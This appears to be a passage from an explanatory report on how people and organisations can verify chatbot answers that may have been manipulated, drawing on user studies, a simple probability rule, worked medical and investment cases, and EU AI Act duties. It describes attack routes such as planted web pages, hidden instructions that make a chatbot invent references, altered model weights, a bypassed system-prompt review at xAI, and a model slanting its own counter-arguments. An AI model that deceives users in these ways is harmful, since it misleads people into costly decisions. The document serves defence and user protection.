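Links to sources can help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people answers to hard factual questions, with or without links and an explanation. Adding links to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Adding only an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers to 83%. With both, agreement with wrong answers was 77%, so the explanation cancelled most of the links' benefit for those answers.

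Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. This difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. Most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages were mostly accurate.

People also noticed some contradictions. According to one explanation, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the difference may be partly due to the questions they answered.

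Opening the link a chatbot cites can expose a falsehood caused by altered model weights if the linked page is accurate, but a page planted to mislead will repeat the falsehood. A hidden instruction can also make a chatbot invent references, which readers will discover only by trying to open them. Looking for contradictions may catch a badly edited model, but a fake customer service page that lists one phone number won't contain any.

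Some chatbots also show a reasoning trace, which is text the model produces before its answer, or a summary of that text. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve, along with AI answers that were wrong half the time. Showing a trace raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75%, while people accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without one. The paper concludes that traces increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but these figures show an increase only for right ones.

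When the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer, people accepted 47% of wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, so the drop from 54% could easily be due to chance. A manipulated model could also write a deliberately weak case against its own answer. Asking a different system for the opposing case might avoid this problem, but the experiment did not test that approach.

Another approach is to tell people how accurate an AI adviser is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. An adviser that was right 20% of the time lowered their accuracy by five percentage points when they didn't know its record, but not when they did. Participants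 typically expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time. An adviser with that accuracy raised theirs by about ten points, whether or not they knew its record.

These disclosures were truthful, but a manipulator who controls the product could publish a false score. One who targets a single subject wouldn't need to, because the product's true average accuracy would stay high. A disclosed accuracy of 95% might even make people more willing to believe the planted answer. The score would protect them only if it came from an outside tester and covered the subject they were asking about.

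### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if whatever made the answer false would not also make the check confirm it. Let *f* be the chance that an answer is false, *s* the chance that the check confirms a false answer, and *t* the chance that it confirms a true one. After the check has confirmed the answer, the chance that it is false is

*fs* / (*fs* + (1 − *f*)*t*)

Suppose an answer has a 10% chance of being false (*f*), and a second source would confirm a true answer 95% of the time (*t*). A second chatbot that usually reads the same poisoned page might confirm a false answer 90% of the time, so its agreement lowers the chance that the answer is false from 10% to only 9.5%. Agreement from a source that would confirm a false answer 1% of the time lowers it to about 0.1%.

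The best check depends on where the falsehood entered the system.

| Where the falsehood entered | Check likely to repeat it | Check likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A web page | Another chatbot that searches the web | A document or phone number the person already has |
| The system prompt | The same chatbot in a new conversation | Another company's chatbot |
| An altered copy of a model | Another product built on that copy | The developer's original model |
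| Training text found across the web | Other models trained on similar text | A reference work that experts maintain |

Users rarely know where a falsehood came from, so it is usually safest to check a claim against a source outside both the AI system and the open web, such as the phone number on the back of a bank card. People also need to reach that source without the chatbot's help, because someone who calls a planted number to ask whether it is genuine will be told that it is. A human expert is not an independent check either if they look up the answer with the same AI tool.

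### Matching the check to the stakes

Users rarely know how likely an answer is to be wrong, but they should check it if the chance of error could plausibly be higher than the cost of the check divided by the possible loss. The following procedure applies this rule and draws on the evidence above, but it has not been tested.

1. Before asking, decide what the question is and what to do if no answer is available.
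2. Consider what would happen if the answer were false. If the loss would be small and easy to undo, act on the answer.
3. Otherwise, identify the claim that the action depends on and check it in a source that the chatbot did not supply.
4. If the loss could be serious or permanent, also ask a qualified person for their own view before showing them the chatbot's answer, and wait for their reply before acting.

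The first step has some indirect support. Liu and colleagues found that people who caught planted errors tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted from the chatbot, while people who missed the errors were more likely to copy whole sections. These are correlations, so telling careless users to read the task first may not make them as accurate as careful ones.

Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for back pain, and it says yes. In fact, the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. He can check whether the two drugs are safe together by reading the leaflet that came with his medicine and asking a pharmacist. As an invented illustration, suppose the check takes $10 worth of his time, one in 100 people who took both drugs would have a serious bleed, and a bleed would be as bad for him as losing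 $50,000. Acting on a false answer would then cost him $500 on average, so the check is worthwhile if the chance of a false answer is above 2%.

A user with a sore back can follow a chatbot's advice to avoid ibuprofen without checking it, because an error would only leave the back sore. But a user should speak to a doctor before following advice to stop taking warfarin, because stopping can lead to a dangerous blood clot.

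Suppose a woman asks a chatbot where to invest $20,000 of retirement savings, and it recommends a fund and links to the company that sells it. She should go directly to the financial regulator's site and look up the company in its register. Fraudsters sometimes copy the name of a real company, so she should also use the contact details in the register rather than those in the answer. If checking takes $100 worth of her time and she could lose the full $20,000, it is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 0.5%.

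The register can't show whether the chatbot has steered her towards an expensive but legitimate fund. To check that, she needs to compare the fund's fees with those of similar funds. If her savings would grow by 5% a year in a cheap fund and 4% in an expensive one, the expensive fund would leave her about $9,200 worse off after 20 years, even if everything the chatbot said about it was true. With this much at stake, she should also ask an adviser who earns no commission from the sale.

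### What organisations can do

An organisation sees many answers and controls some of the software, so it can take precautions that an individual can't. A hospital or bank can log each question and answer with the model version, the system prompt and a copy of every page the system retrieved. Saving only the links isn't enough, because planted pages may disappear, as those behind Alex Rivlin's false phone number seem to have done. If a customer reports a false number, the bank can search the log to find and warn everyone else who received it. Logging doesn't protect the first victim, and it creates a store of private questions that the bank also has to protect. This advice is based on ordinary security practice, not on trials showing that logging reduces harm.

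Companies also need control over changes to their system prompts. xAI had a review process, but whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 got around it. A stronger control is software that refuses any change without a second person's approval and regularly compares the hash of the prompt in use with the hash of the approved version. After each change, staff can rerun a fixed set of questions on subjects where a false answer would do serious harm. The Grok incidents show why such controls are needed, but not how well they work. The controls also can't prevent manipulation that a company's own managers approve.

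In laboratory tests, feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong but made them more willing to follow a falsehood from an adviser that had previously been right. An organisation can reduce the second effect by recording outcomes separately for each subject, so that thousands of good answers about opening hours don't hide bad ones about drug doses. But the outcome of a pension decision may not be clear for decades, and a patient who gets worse may have had the right treatment.

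Human review is also less reliable than it sounds. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI predictions misled even hospital clinicians. Reviewers need enough time to consult an independent source and the authority to overrule the AI without a manager's permission. It may also help if they record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, because this makes them think about the case first.

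An organisation can measure whether its reviewers catch errors by adding known false answers to their work, with safeguards to keep those answers from reaching customers. If a reviewer approves 18 of 20 such answers, the reviewer is catching only about 10% of errors. Researchers measure over-reliance in a similar way, but experiments on individuals can't show how well the method would work among busy staff who know their employer sometimes tests them.

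### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to be protected from manipulation. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* says high-risk AI systems must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. They must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or ready-made components. The Act also requires record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, according to a passage reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

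*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. According to National Law Review, the stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and credit assessment, and the products include medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

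The same regulation softened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Most personal decisions fall outside Article 15. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because someone asks it about warfarin or a pension. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the July changes did not postpone the duties for general-purpose AI models or most transparency duties. But knowing that an answer comes from an AI system doesn't help a user judge whether it is true. Article 55 also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattacks, but a fraudster can plant a phone number on a public web page without attacking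 the model.

Article 15 is also poorly suited to some kinds of manipulation. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. They interpret the robustness and cybersecurity rules as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, but a falsehood planted on one subject may barely affect measured performance. Article 15's reference to unauthorised third parties does not obviously cover a company that slants its own chatbot. Article 5, which already applies, bans deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. This could cover a clinic that secretly instructs its chatbot to sell unnecessary scans, but someone would have to discover the instruction and connect it to the harm.

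Official guidance on AI data security is voluntary. The *AI Data Security* guide, which recommends hashes and digital signatures, covers the data supply chain, deliberately altered data and data drift, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*. Data drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives, which can make the system less accurate even without an attack. Alston & Bird (2025) explain that the guide warns particularly about huge collections of web text whose sources nobody has verified, and that one remedy is a formal policy for acquiring data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages government agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guide.

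A hospital could use this guidance to question its AI suppliers, but a patient using a public chatbot at home can't do this. Ordinary fraud law still applies to anyone who plants a false phone number, though enforcing it depends on the police identifying them.
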